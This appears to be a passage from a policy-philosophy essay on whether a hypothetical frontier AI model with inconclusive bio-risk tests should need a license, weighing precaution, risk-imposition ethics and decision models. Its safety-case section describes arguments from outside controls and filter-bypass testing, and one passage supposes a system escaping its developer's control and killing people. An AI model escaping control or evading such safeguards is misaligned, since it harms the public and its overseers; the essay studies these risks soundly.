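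The first step, which treats the precautionary principle as binding international law, is open to dispute. The European Commission also took this view in 2000, but Sunstein quotes two scholars who wrote in 1997 that opinion was still divided on whether the principle had become binding custom, and an American official who compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. Even if both steps succeed, they establish only a duty to do something about the risk. A government might argue that a transparency rule with a power to block dangerous models was enough, so the case for licensing needs further support.

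The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes furthest by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It would stop the hypothetical model only if that model was a step toward superintelligence, and the statement does not specify where such steps begin.

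The first condition sets a high standard of proof. A substantial minority of skeptical scientists could keep the ban in place, and researchers would have to reach a consensus without building the system they were judging. They could study weaker systems and develop theory, but Thierer's objection to banning experiments would still apply, and so would the reply that the objection assumes mistakes can be corrected. The second condition is not a test of safety, since the public could refuse even if every scientist were satisfied.

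### Whether precaution and innovation conflict

Since 2013 a group of industrial companies in the European Union has promoted an "innovation principle", under which lawmakers should fully assess and address how any proposed rule would affect innovation. Some critics see this as a lobbying device to weaken precaution. Kaivanto argues that the innovation and precautionary principles are compatible in their weak forms, because each requires regulators to consider consequences they might otherwise leave out. Weak precaution covers the consequences of missing a harm, and the weak innovation principle covers those of a false alarm, such as the benefits people lose when a harmless product stays off the market.

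Kaivanto combines the losses from false alarms and missed harms in one model of a regulator who must act on imperfect tests. The regulator weights the loss from each error by how likely a product is to be safe or dangerous before testing. If false alarms do little enough damage relative to missed harms, the regulator should restrict the product without waiting for better evidence, which is the red light of weak precaution. If false alarms do enough relative damage, the regulator should permit the product at once, which is the green light of the innovation principle. In between is an amber range, where the regulator should wait and monitor.

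The width of the amber range depends on how well the tests separate dangerous products from safe ones. If they can't separate them at all, the range disappears, leaving only red and green. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a missed harm is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of one unit, the expected loss is 0.9 from restricting the model and 2 from permitting it, so the light is red. If a missed harm is only five times as bad, the expected loss from permitting falls to 0.5 and the light turns green. Kaivanto uses this to explain why distrust of science polarizes people. Those who think the tests are worthless have no reason to wait for results, so they demand either a ban or no restrictions, depending on which error they fear more.

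The strong forms do not fit this model. A strong precautionary principle may treat some losses as infinite, so that no benefit can justify them. A strong innovation principle can treat lost progress the same way. Kaivanto places the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, in the strong innovation group because it argued in 2019 that speculative concerns should not hold back AI's concrete benefits.

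Kaivanto's argument shows that someone can consistently hold both weak principles, but people who hold both may still disagree about a particular release. The developer and the commuters in the hypothetical case would differ greatly over how bad a missed harm would be. Neither weak principle assigns the burden of proof, so neither settles whose estimate prevails.

The amber range does suggest one practical compromise, the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries a product under supervision with a small number of users for a limited time. These restrictions limit the harm from a mistake while the regulator learns. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit particular applications of general-purpose models but not the models themselves. A hospital could try an AI diagnostic tool on a few hundred patients, but no comparable trial covers everything people might do with a general-purpose model.

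### Proof of safety and safety cases

Opponents of strong precaution often say that a duty to prove safety amounts to a ban. Sachs quotes Ronald Bailey, who compared it to demanding that a newborn baby prove it will never become a serial killer. Some advocates of precaution have invited this objection. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate subcommittee that risky activities should wait until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur". Kaivanto points out that this standard is stricter than proof beyond reasonable doubt. No general-purpose model could meet it, so the objection would be correct against a law that required literal proof.

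Sachs answers that strong precaution assigns the burden of proof but leaves the standard to legislation. For example, American law requires pesticide makers to show that a product will have no "unreasonable adverse effects", which is very different from showing that it will have no adverse effects at all.

For AI, the main proposal for such a standard is a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptably low in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make. The first is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. If it is able to, the developer could argue that outside controls would prevent it from doing so. If the controls might fail, the developer could argue that the system would behave well anyway. If people can no longer judge this themselves, the developer could rely on the assessment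 of AI advisers that have earned people's trust.

The developer in the hypothetical case cannot yet make the first argument, because its tests were inconclusive. If licensing depended only on the model's abilities, the developer would have to wait. With a safety case, it can argue from its controls instead. It would have to describe the help an attacker would need, show how often its filters block requests for that help when skilled testers try to get around them, and estimate how quickly its staff would notice and close a suspicious account. A regulator could then challenge each step. If slow detection was the main weakness, the developer would know to improve it during a delay.

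This route is much less promising for a developer that wants to publish the model's weights, because users could remove the filters and nobody could close their accounts. The developer would probably have to show that the model itself could not provide the dangerous help. Until better tests made that possible, the licensing rule would in practice ban publishing weights, even though it did not demand literal proof.

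A safety case can also fail because the review is poor. The developer writes the case, knows the system best and wants approval. Sachs concedes that an agency without enough money or staff may provide no more than a "fig leaf", and cites the lax oversight before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Even a competent reviewer needs to know how low a risk must be to count as "acceptably low". The European Commission treats this as a political question whose answer depends on what is acceptable to "the society on which the risk is imposed."

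## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

The commuters in the hypothetical case did not agree to the release. If no attack follows, they lose nothing, and most never learn that the tests were inconclusive. Whether the developer has still wronged them by exposing them to the risk matters for the choice of default. If it has, a licensing law is easier to defend, even though it also delays models that would have turned out to be harmless.

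Philosophers who believe in individual rights have trouble saying when imposing a risk on someone violates that person's rights. If it always does, nobody may drive a car, since any driver might kill a pedestrian. If it never does, a man may play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger as long as the gun doesn't fire. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) discusses two ways to permit ordinary activities. We could count only risks above a threshold as violations, or accept that people may sometimes infringe rights but owe compensation when they do.

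A probability threshold doesn't separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines a man who plays Russian roulette on a stranger for amusement, using a revolver picked at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. With six chambers in each gun, the stranger's chance of dying is one in 600,000. A bystander could still rightly stop the man by force, and no amount of amusement would excuse what he does. Making toast also carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbor, but nobody may use force to prevent that. With enough revolvers, the game would be less likely to kill someone than making toast, and it would still be unacceptable.

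### Nozick on prohibition and compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asked why people shouldn't be free to do anything to each other as long as they pay full compensation afterwards. Part of his answer was that people would live in fear. A man who hears that his neighbor broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbor lucky. But if a stranger says that he might break the man's arm next month, and will pay him $2,000 if he does, the man will spend the month afraid. The stranger would compensate only the people he attacked, so the others he frightened would get nothing. Nozick concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in prohibiting such acts.

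Many risks are too small to frighten anyone, so he also considered a cutoff based on the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. He could not find a principled way to set it. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates a right, so there is no minimum harm from which to derive a cutoff.

That left Nozick with three possible rules for a risky act: society could forbid it, allow it if the actor compensates everyone it injures, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone it endangers. He thought paying everyone endangered would be fairest but hugely expensive to administer. Paying only the injured is cheaper but works badly for deaths, because the victims can't collect. He suggested that people could sell, while alive, the right to whatever payment their estates would receive if they were killed.

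Neither payment rule suits the hypothetical release. The developer could not calculate and pay what it owes to everyone its model endangers, and it might not have enough money to compensate the victims of a mass-casualty attack. Nozick asked of such problems in general, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" But he also recognized that prohibition can disadvantage the people it restricts. A person with epilepsy might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone, so he thought that those who forbid such a person to drive, in order to protect themselves, should compensate for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. He did not think a factory's neighbors owed the manufacturer anything for stopping it from using an efficient but dangerous process, if it had other profitable options. An AI company that has to hold back one model while it sells several others is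 more like the manufacturer than the driver.

Some libertarians think Nozick allowed far too much coercion in response to risk. His argument for a minimal state depends on letting a dominant protection agency forbid other people's methods of enforcing justice against its clients. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, points out that the agency may do this even when it only lacks enough information to tell whether a method is reliable. The economist Murray Rothbard objected that once fear of other people's risky activities can justify coercion, "any tyranny becomes justified". Nozick's reasoning would also allow a government to restrict an AI model because tests were inconclusive.

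Warren would allow force only against aggressive acts, such as a robber breaking into a house. He concedes that this rule would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. This is a serious gap for AI licensing, because releasing a powerful model is more like a dangerous experiment than a burglary.

### A right that yields to enough good

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts the seemingly absurd conclusion that everyone has a right against even the smallest imposed risk. He argues that this right would not forbid almost all action, because rights are not absolute. A man who will die without a drug may take a little from the supply of a neighbor who is away on vacation, although the neighbor owns it and the man will owe compensation. In general, McCarthy argues, a person may infringe a right if the good that results sufficiently outweighs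 the burden on the right's holder.

He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. The pleasure of a country drive is therefore enough to justify the tiny risk to people living by the road. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting an injured passenger to a hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is so dangerous that it is normally permissible only with that person's consent.

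McCarthy's view also handles risks spread over many people better than a threshold does. In one of his examples, a man wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbor faces a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk. A threshold set between those two probabilities would protect the neighbor but none of the people by the river, even though the expected number of deaths is one for the river and only 0.00001 for the pond. McCarthy instead counts a million small infringements that together make a strong objection, though he admits that philosophers have no settled theory of how rights add up. An AI release may likewise impose a very small risk on each of billions of people.

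The example also shows that only benefits a safer option wouldn't provide can help justify a risk. The man can't justify polluting the river by pointing to the value of getting rid of the chemical, because he could do that safely. Polluting only saves him the cost of safe disposal. Similarly, if a developer could first offer its model to a few supervised customers, the only benefits it can cite in defense of an immediate general release are those people would miss during the supervised stage.

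McCarthy suggests that roulette is still worse than driving, even at equal odds, because the player intends to impose the risk while the driver only foresees it. Smith finds this unconvincing. Suppose the player's toaster is broken, and somebody offers him toast if he pulls the trigger. He does not want to endanger the stranger, but his conduct is hardly any better than if he did.

Smith's own explanation depends on whether a death would need explaining. If the gun killed the stranger, nobody would wonder how it could have happened, since the bullet had to be in some chamber. If the toaster killed the neighbor, investigators would look for faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith therefore proposes a right against acts whose normal outcomes include someone's death, however improbable that death is.

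A regulator can therefore ask whether an attack using the hypothetical model would need much explanation. It would not if the model can guide a novice through every step and millions of people can use it, but it would if the attacker also needed rare skills and the lucky failure of several other safeguards. The inconclusive tests don't show which description is correct. Smith also thinks that independent factors reduce a person's responsibility for a death, and a malicious user could be one, but this is a weaker excuse for a developer that expects some of its users to be malicious.

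### Judging the release by its evidence or its outcome

In "Imposing Risks" (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined turning on her stove and, through an accident she couldn't have foreseen, causing her neighbor's death. She held that she was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. According to McCarthy, she found it hard to see what was wrong with judging an act by its actual consequences, though she did not endorse that view. On such a view, a developer that released a model after careless testing would have done nothing wrong if the model turned out to cause no harm.

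Nobody can apply that standard on the day of a release. According to a review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek would instead judge a risk by the evidence that a reasonable person would have gathered. His standard includes a duty to investigate before acting. Under it, the developer in the hypothetical case could wrong the commuters by releasing its model before running an obvious further test, even if the model proved safe. The developer would not wrong them by missing a danger that no reasonable investigation could have found.

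### Prospects beforehand and losses afterwards

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether an act can be justified to each person it affects. They compare individual complaints instead of adding them up, so many small benefits cannot outweigh one very large loss. They disagree about how to compare complaints when nobody knows who will lose.

Suppose a vaccine would spare a million children a painful illness but kill one of them at random. Before the vaccination, each child faces a one-in-a-million chance of death and is certain to avoid the illness. Most parents would accept that risk. In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), Johann Frick defended judging risks this way, giving each person's complaint about a possible death less weight when that death is less likely.

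After the vaccination, one child is dead and the others have merely avoided some pain. If the dead child's complaint counts in full, it is stronger than anyone else's, and the vaccination was wrong. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that when we know someone will suffer a loss, not knowing who is no reason to discount that person's complaint. But if contractualists count every eventual death in full, they have to forbid a great deal, including air travel, which sooner or later kills somebody on the ground. Frick's approach avoids this but has difficulty with risks spread over many people. As Smith notes, it measures each complaint by a probability, so it gives little reason to object to pouring the chemical into the river.

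In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, which gives way only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly qualifies, because drivers endanger other people and in return accept the danger from other people's driving.

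Charles Fried had earlier described a similar exchange, in which people allow each other to impose the normal risks of life. Nozick objected that children who die from those risks never get to impose them in return. The exchange is even more one-sided for AI, because commuters do not expose the developer to a comparable danger. If the exchange is fair, it must be because of what the model does for them.

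### When everyone faces the same catastrophe

In the river case, if the risks are independent, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one person dies and almost no chance that thousands do. If a machine instead had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all million people at once and no chance of killing only some of them, each person would face the same risk as before, and the expected number of deaths would still be one.

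Frick's method gives the same verdict on the river and the machine, because it depends only on each person's prospects. Weighting complaints by the probability that anyone will die gives a stranger result. The machine then seems much less objectionable than the river, because it almost certainly kills nobody. The machine is also fairer in one respect, because nobody benefits while a neighbor dies.

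But a failure of the machine would remove what made the other risks tolerable. When a plane crashes, people can still compensate the victims' families and fix the fault, and millions continue to benefit from flying. If the machine goes wrong, nobody is left to pay compensation, learn from the mistake or enjoy the benefits. An attack using the hypothetical model would probably fall somewhere in between, killing many people but leaving many survivors who had found the model useful.

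Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers the extreme case where AI might kill everyone. He compares Sam Altman, deciding whether to release GPT-5, with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Häggström notes that GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but that billions of lives are at stake, nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, and the driver, unlike Altman, asks his passengers. He concludes that Altman has a greater duty of restraint than the driver.

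Häggström would accept a one-in-10^30 chance of extinction from a model's release, which is far below the danger of crossing a street. At one in a million, the expected death toll would be 8,000, though he hesitates to rely on expected values when the probability is so small and the loss so large. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI development as a whole, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately, because at 2 percent each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

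He wrote just before OpenAI released GPT-5. No catastrophe followed, but that would have been likely even if the risk had been several percent. He puts the current risk from AI well into double digits, which many experts dispute. His point about permission doesn't depend on that estimate and also applies to the smaller attack in the hypothetical case.

### Depending on someone else's decision

Commuters might also object to having no control over the decision, whatever the probability of harm. In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) develop this complaint using the republican idea of domination, or subjection to someone else's arbitrary power. They distinguish who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. Under the liberty-first default, the developer decides and profits, while the commuters are exposed to the risk.

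Following Maheshwari and Nyholm, they call a risk dominating if the people exposed to it depend on a more powerful decision-maker and can't limit its ability to expose them. Their example is a robotaxi service. Passengers depend on the company, but they chose to ride and can hold it to account. Pedestrians and other drivers made no such choice, and they can't keep the cars off their roads unless they get the service banned. Only traffic law limits what the company may decide. The company therefore dominates them even if its cars never hit anyone.

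This explains how the commuters could have a complaint even though nothing happened to them. It also explains why a transparency rule would only partly answer that complaint, since they would know about the risk but still could not stop the release. A license gives them more protection if the regulator applies known rules that bind the developer. Douglas and colleagues argue that the developer's own ethical responsibilities can also prevent domination. That seems too generous, because a duty that the developer can safely ignore gives the people exposed no control.

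Licensing would also make both the patient who wants the model and the commuters who fear it dependent on the regulator. If officials can refuse a license for any reason, they have the same kind of arbitrary power that made the developer's position objectionable. Published criteria, reasons for each decision and a right of appeal would limit that power, but they would not remove Howard's worry about how much power a licensing board would hold.

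### Whether benefits make up for the risk

Defenders of a release can reply that the people exposed also gain from it. The commuters may use the model, or receive medicines it helped discover. This reply has real weight under Hansson's rule. If a model carried a one-in-a-billion risk for each commuter and noticeably improved their health care, it would probably work to their advantage.

But benefiting from a risk is not the same as agreeing to it. The taxi driver still ought to ask the passengers, even though they would save five minutes. The benefits may also go mainly to people who face no more danger than everyone else. Someone who never uses AI bears the same risk from a pandemic as the company's shareholders do, and probably has less money to avoid it.

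The overall benefits of technological progress cannot by themselves settle whether a particular release is fair to the people it puts at risk. Defenders could argue that progress has made nearly everyone better off, so each new technology is part of a fair bargain. But this argument would justify any single risk, however reckless, because the total would remain favorable. A commuter can welcome vaccines and electricity and still ask what this release adds. When the tests are inconclusive, nobody can show that the benefit to the commuter exceeds the danger.

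### Whether a vote can replace individual consent

A patient can refuse an operation, but eight billion people can't each have a veto over an AI model because, as Häggström explains, following Hansson, such a veto would in effect prohibit every project that affects many people. Hansson still would not call anything weaker than a veto informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". McCarthy thinks that people who impose a risk should often ask permission first, but not when asking would be unduly difficult, for instance because the risk reaches a huge number of people.

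Häggström argues for democratic consent to the risk, rather than letting the developer decide alone. He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He believes no country has had such an election, though he cites polls suggesting that most people in the West want to slow the race toward superintelligence.

A vote is an imperfect substitute for individual consent. The consent principle that Warren uses justifies an institution only to the people who consented, so a majority can't waive the rights of those who voted no. Children and people in other countries can't vote, although a pathogen would reach them too. A vote does address much of the complaint about domination, because voters can limit the decision-maker and later replace it. An international agreement could extend some of that control to other countries, but only through their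 governments.

Democratic approval need not favor licensing. A legislature could hear the evidence and choose the liberty-first default, and the developer could then reasonably claim public permission. The developer could not claim it merely because no legislature had acted. For approval to be informed, the public must also know that the tests were inconclusive, so anyone who relies on this argument has reason to support at least a transparency rule.

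### Deaths from delay

The hardest reply to answer is that delaying a model also kills people who never agreed to the delay, such as patients whom doctors would have saved with the model's help. Estimates of the number of such deaths vary greatly, but the reply applies even if there is only one.

Many philosophers think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, but this favors delaying a model's release less clearly than it may seem. They might say that disease kills a patient whom the model could have helped save, whereas the release would cause the deaths in an attack. But a regulator who holds back the model stops someone else from helping, much like a person who restrains a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns. And if a user misuses the model, the attacker kills, while the developer has supplied the means. The developer would be a more direct cause of the deaths if the system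 escaped its control and killed people without anyone telling it to.

Still, if a lifeguard is about to drive a motorboat through a crowd of bathers, a bystander may stop him until the way is clear, even though the swimmer he is trying to save may drown. The swimmer has a strong claim to help, but a weaker claim to help that endangers other people. Fog over the water can justify holding the boat briefly while someone looks for bathers, and inconclusive tests can justify a similarly brief delay in licensing an AI system while evaluators look for risks to others.

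Whether a delay is justified can depend on whether deaths that the release helps cause count more than deaths it would have prevented. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people would die because of a two-month delay, which would let the developer remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that would kill 50,000. The attack risk amounts to 50 expected deaths, so if all deaths count equally, the developer should release the model now. If deaths that the release helps cause count three times as much, the risk counts as 150 deaths and the delay is justified. Even with that weighting, the delay would not be justified if removing the risk took a year and 600 people died as a result.

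The regulator in the hypothetical case doesn't know that the chance is one in a thousand. If the chance could be anywhere from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, the weighted loss ranges from 15 to 1,500, and the same moral view could support either decision about the two-month delay. The regulator could reduce the conflict by letting hospitals use the model under supervision during the delay, which would help the patient without giving every potential attacker access.

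## Models of when to permit, forbid or wait

The regulator in the hypothetical case can permit the release, forbid it, or wait and find out more. Economists and philosophers have built models of this choice. The regulator can use them to work out how much it would have to learn for waiting to make sense, and to see which assumptions lead people to opposite conclusions. It can't use them to determine how dangerous a system is.

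### The release threshold

Suppose a system is dangerous with probability p. Releasing it brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it is dangerous, so the expected value of release is (1 − p)B − pL. This value is positive only if p is below B/(B + L). With a benefit of 100 and a loss of 1,900, the threshold is 5 percent. Page's 30 percent standard for the nausea drug comes from the same formula, with a benefit of $300 million and a net loss of $700 million.

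Now suppose the evidence places p between 1 and 10 percent. Release is worth 80 at 1 percent and −100 at 10 percent, while forbidding it is worth zero, so the evidence doesn't settle the decision even though everyone agrees the system is probably safe. Averaging the estimates, as in the earlier example of ten advisers, may not help much. If six advisers say 1 percent and four say 10 percent, the average is 4.6 percent and the regulator should permit the release. If one adviser switches to the higher figure, the average rises to 5.5 percent and the regulator should forbid it.

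The size of the loss is uncertain too. If L is 3,800, the threshold falls to about 2.6 percent. A developer that would bear only part of the loss has a higher threshold than society does, and racing against rivals gives it another reason to hurry, as Gan (2026) calculates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose p, the probability that the system is dangerous, is 4 percent, so that releasing it now is worth 20. The regulator could instead hold it back for a year of testing, which reduces the benefit by a tenth, from 100 to 90. If the test catches every dangerous system, only safe ones reach the public, and waiting is worth 0.96 × 90, or 86.4. If the test catches half of the dangerous systems, waiting is worth 48.4. If it catches none, waiting is worth 10.4, which is less than releasing the system now.

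Delay is therefore worthwhile only if the regulator learns enough from it. In this example, the test has to catch at least about 13 percent of dangerous systems. This threshold is low because a year's delay reduces expected benefits by only 9.6, while the expected loss from a dangerous release is 76.

Waiting is harder to justify when p is far from the 5 percent threshold. It has to be better than releasing the system now if p is below the threshold, and better than forbidding the system if p is above it.

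| Chance that the system is dangerous | Best choice without waiting | Value of that choice | Share of dangerous systems the test must catch for waiting to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 80 | 52% |
| 4% | Release | 20 | 13% |
| 5% | Either | 0 | 10% |
| 8% | Forbid | 0 | 46% |
| 10% | Forbid | 0 | 57% |

If a test catches 60 percent of dangerous systems, waiting for its results is the best choice when the risk is between 1 and 10 percent. People who disagree about where the risk falls in that range could still agree to wait. This is a strong argument for a temporary delay, but it requires a test that can find the danger.

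These figures also assume that the test never flags a safe system. If it flags one safe system in ten and the regulator permanently blocks those systems, waiting for a test that catches half of dangerous systems is worth about 39.8 instead of 48.4. The lowest useful catch rate at p = 4 percent also rises, from 13 to 24 percent. If the same test flags more than about a third of safe systems, releasing now is better than waiting.

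A test that flags half of all systems at random gives no information about which are dangerous. A regulator who blocked every flagged system would reduce the value of waiting from 10.4 to 5.2. Running a second, different test on flagged systems would avoid some of these false alarms but lengthen the delay.

### Releases that nobody can undo

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of waiting for decisions about land. In "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when people would later learn more about the benefits of preserving it. A community can develop preserved land later but can't restore land it has developed. Arrow and Fisher showed that this asymmetry favors preservation even for someone who cares only about expected value. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same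 year. "Option value" is the economists' term for the extra value of keeping such a choice open.

In the example, the regulator can still release the system after the test, but nobody can recall model weights once strangers have copied them. A regulator who ignored the option value of waiting would compare 20 for release with zero for prohibition, and permit the release.

The argument for waiting is weaker if the developer can withdraw the system. Suppose p is still 4 percent, but the developer runs the model on its own computers and could shut it down in time to avoid half the loss. Release now is worth 58, and the test must catch about 25 percent of dangerous systems to justify the delay. If a shutdown would avoid nine-tenths of the loss, release now is worth 88.4, which is more than waiting is worth even if the test is perfect. Option value is therefore a much stronger reason to delay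 publishing weights than to delay a service that the developer controls. But withdrawal helps only if the developer notices the danger in time, because closing an attacker's account doesn't stop a pathogen that is already spreading.

Larry Epstein (1980) later showed that the prospect of learning more can justify either more or less caution in earlier decisions. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) examined the question for activities whose damage accumulates, such as pollution. People who expect better information later may reasonably take more risk today, because they can adjust once they know more. The right choice depends on how strongly they dislike risk and how much they would set aside against an uncertain future.

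The example avoids this complication because it involves a single system and a regulator who cares only about expected value. The complication arises when the regulator must decide how widely to allow AI and can tighten the rules later.

### Delays that nobody can undo

Some harms from delay are also permanent, such as the deaths of patients the AI would have saved and perhaps the loss of a lead over a rival country. The figure of 10 for a year's delay might not include all of them.

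Suppose that a disaster only this model could prevent might also occur during the delay, causing a loss of 1,900. A regulator who assumes that holding a system back is always the safe choice in effect sets the chance of that disaster to zero. With a test that catches half of dangerous systems, waiting is worth 48.4 ignoring the disaster, compared with 20 for release, so release is better once the chance of the disaster exceeds about 1.5 percent.

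A temporary delay can also become permanent. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) warns that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. If there is a 60 percent chance that the regulator never lifts a one-year hold, waiting for the same test is worth 19.4, slightly less than release. Legislators could reduce this risk by making a hold expire unless the regulator renews it and gives reasons.

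### Losses with no clear limit

The example has only one possible loss, but a real release could cause anything from a small accident to human extinction. In "On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change" (2009), Martin Weitzman studied cases in which the probability of a loss falls more slowly than its size grows. The expected loss can then grow without limit, and it depends mostly on extreme outcomes, about which people have the least evidence.

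Adding a rare, very large loss to the example has a similar effect. Suppose a dangerous system causes a loss of 1,900 in 99 cases out of 100 and a loss of one million in the other. The average loss is then 11,881, and the release threshold falls from 5 percent to about 0.8 percent. The rare case accounts for more than four-fifths of the average. Two regulators could therefore reach opposite decisions only because one thinks the rare case is a tenth as likely as the other does.

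Winter and Bullock respond to arguments that treat extinction as an infinite loss by saying that the benefits of AI may be just as "infinite", since AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They are right that infinity can't decide the matter if it appears on both sides. But AI causing extinction and AI preventing a catastrophe may not be equally likely, so the regulator still has to compare the evidence for each. If nobody can give usable probabilities, Gardiner's worst-case rule may apply, provided his conditions are met.

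### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

Another way to avoid infinities is to treat extinction as a very large but finite loss. Jones (2023) does this in *The A.I. Dilemma* by using the value people place on a year of their own lives. Jones puts this value at about $250,000 in the United States, roughly six times average yearly consumption.

Jones first imagines AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but might kill everyone. The loss from extinction is valued at six years' consumption, so at a 1 percent yearly risk, the expected loss from another year of AI is 6 percent of a year's consumption. The gain is 10 percent, so society should continue. At a 2 percent risk, the expected loss is 12 percent, and society should stop immediately. Jones says both risk figures are made up, but they show that the decision can depend on a difference no current test could measure.

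Even if the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, society should eventually stop AI-driven growth, because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare, the best time to stop in the model is after 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. If extra consumption loses its value faster, at a rate economists commonly assume, the best time to stop is after 4.5 years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction.

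In a second model, society faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. In the table, a higher coefficient means that extra consumption loses its value faster.

| Coefficient | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% yearly growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
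| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does, because consumption can make people only so much better off. Longer life justifies much more risk. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people could then rationally accept a risk of more than one in four.

So a defender of rapid development who predicts great wealth hasn't yet justified a 5 percent risk of extinction. A credible prediction of much longer lives would do more to justify it. The difference grows when the distant future gets more weight. With a coefficient of 2 and infinite consumption, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if death rates stay the same, but raises it from about 30 to 91 percent if they halve.

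Jones leaves out safety research and the option to wait, and acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can't be reduced any further. So the percentages in the table can't justify releasing a system now if a few months' work would make it safer. The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though many people would consider the first much worse.

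### Learning while a technology spreads

The model in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) includes learning. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors can't go back to the old technology, and the damage is greater if the new technology is more capable. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will happen.

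Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should usually adopt a new technology slowly at first and speed up later. In their example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of eventually causing a disaster, after 20 years on average. If it did, half the sectors would be unable to switch back to the old technology, and the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever happen falls to about 8 percent. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

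In the model, if the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when something goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay matters less. This result holds only when the possible damage is large. If a sector's damage would be smaller than the output it gets from the new technology, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

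These results depend on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn from real use. That generally favors faster adoption, because regulators can find problems sooner and respond to them.

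Each assumption fits some harms better than others. Laboratory tests won't reveal how years of chatbot use affect schoolchildren, so wider use may be the only way to find out. But testers can study whether a model helps people make a pathogen without releasing the model to the public.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that society could experiment by adopting the technology in a few sectors first. They also show that a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with little potential for harm may use the technology freely while the others must wait until a set date, can improve on having no regulation. Limiting use by sector would not work for published weights, since anyone can download the model and use it in any sector.

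### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He starts with a choice between launching it immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching then increases life expectancy if the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be one in three.

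The 97 percent figure is not a recommendation to launch at that risk, because people may be able to reduce the risk by waiting. A simplified version of Bostrom's reasoning shows how long they should wait. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of them die each year. Suppose the risk from AI is 20 percent and safety researchers can remove a tenth of it in a year. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent, which just offsets the deaths. At a 50 percent risk, the gain is 10 percent, so waiting is clearly better. At a 5 percent risk, the gain is only about half a percent, so launching is better.

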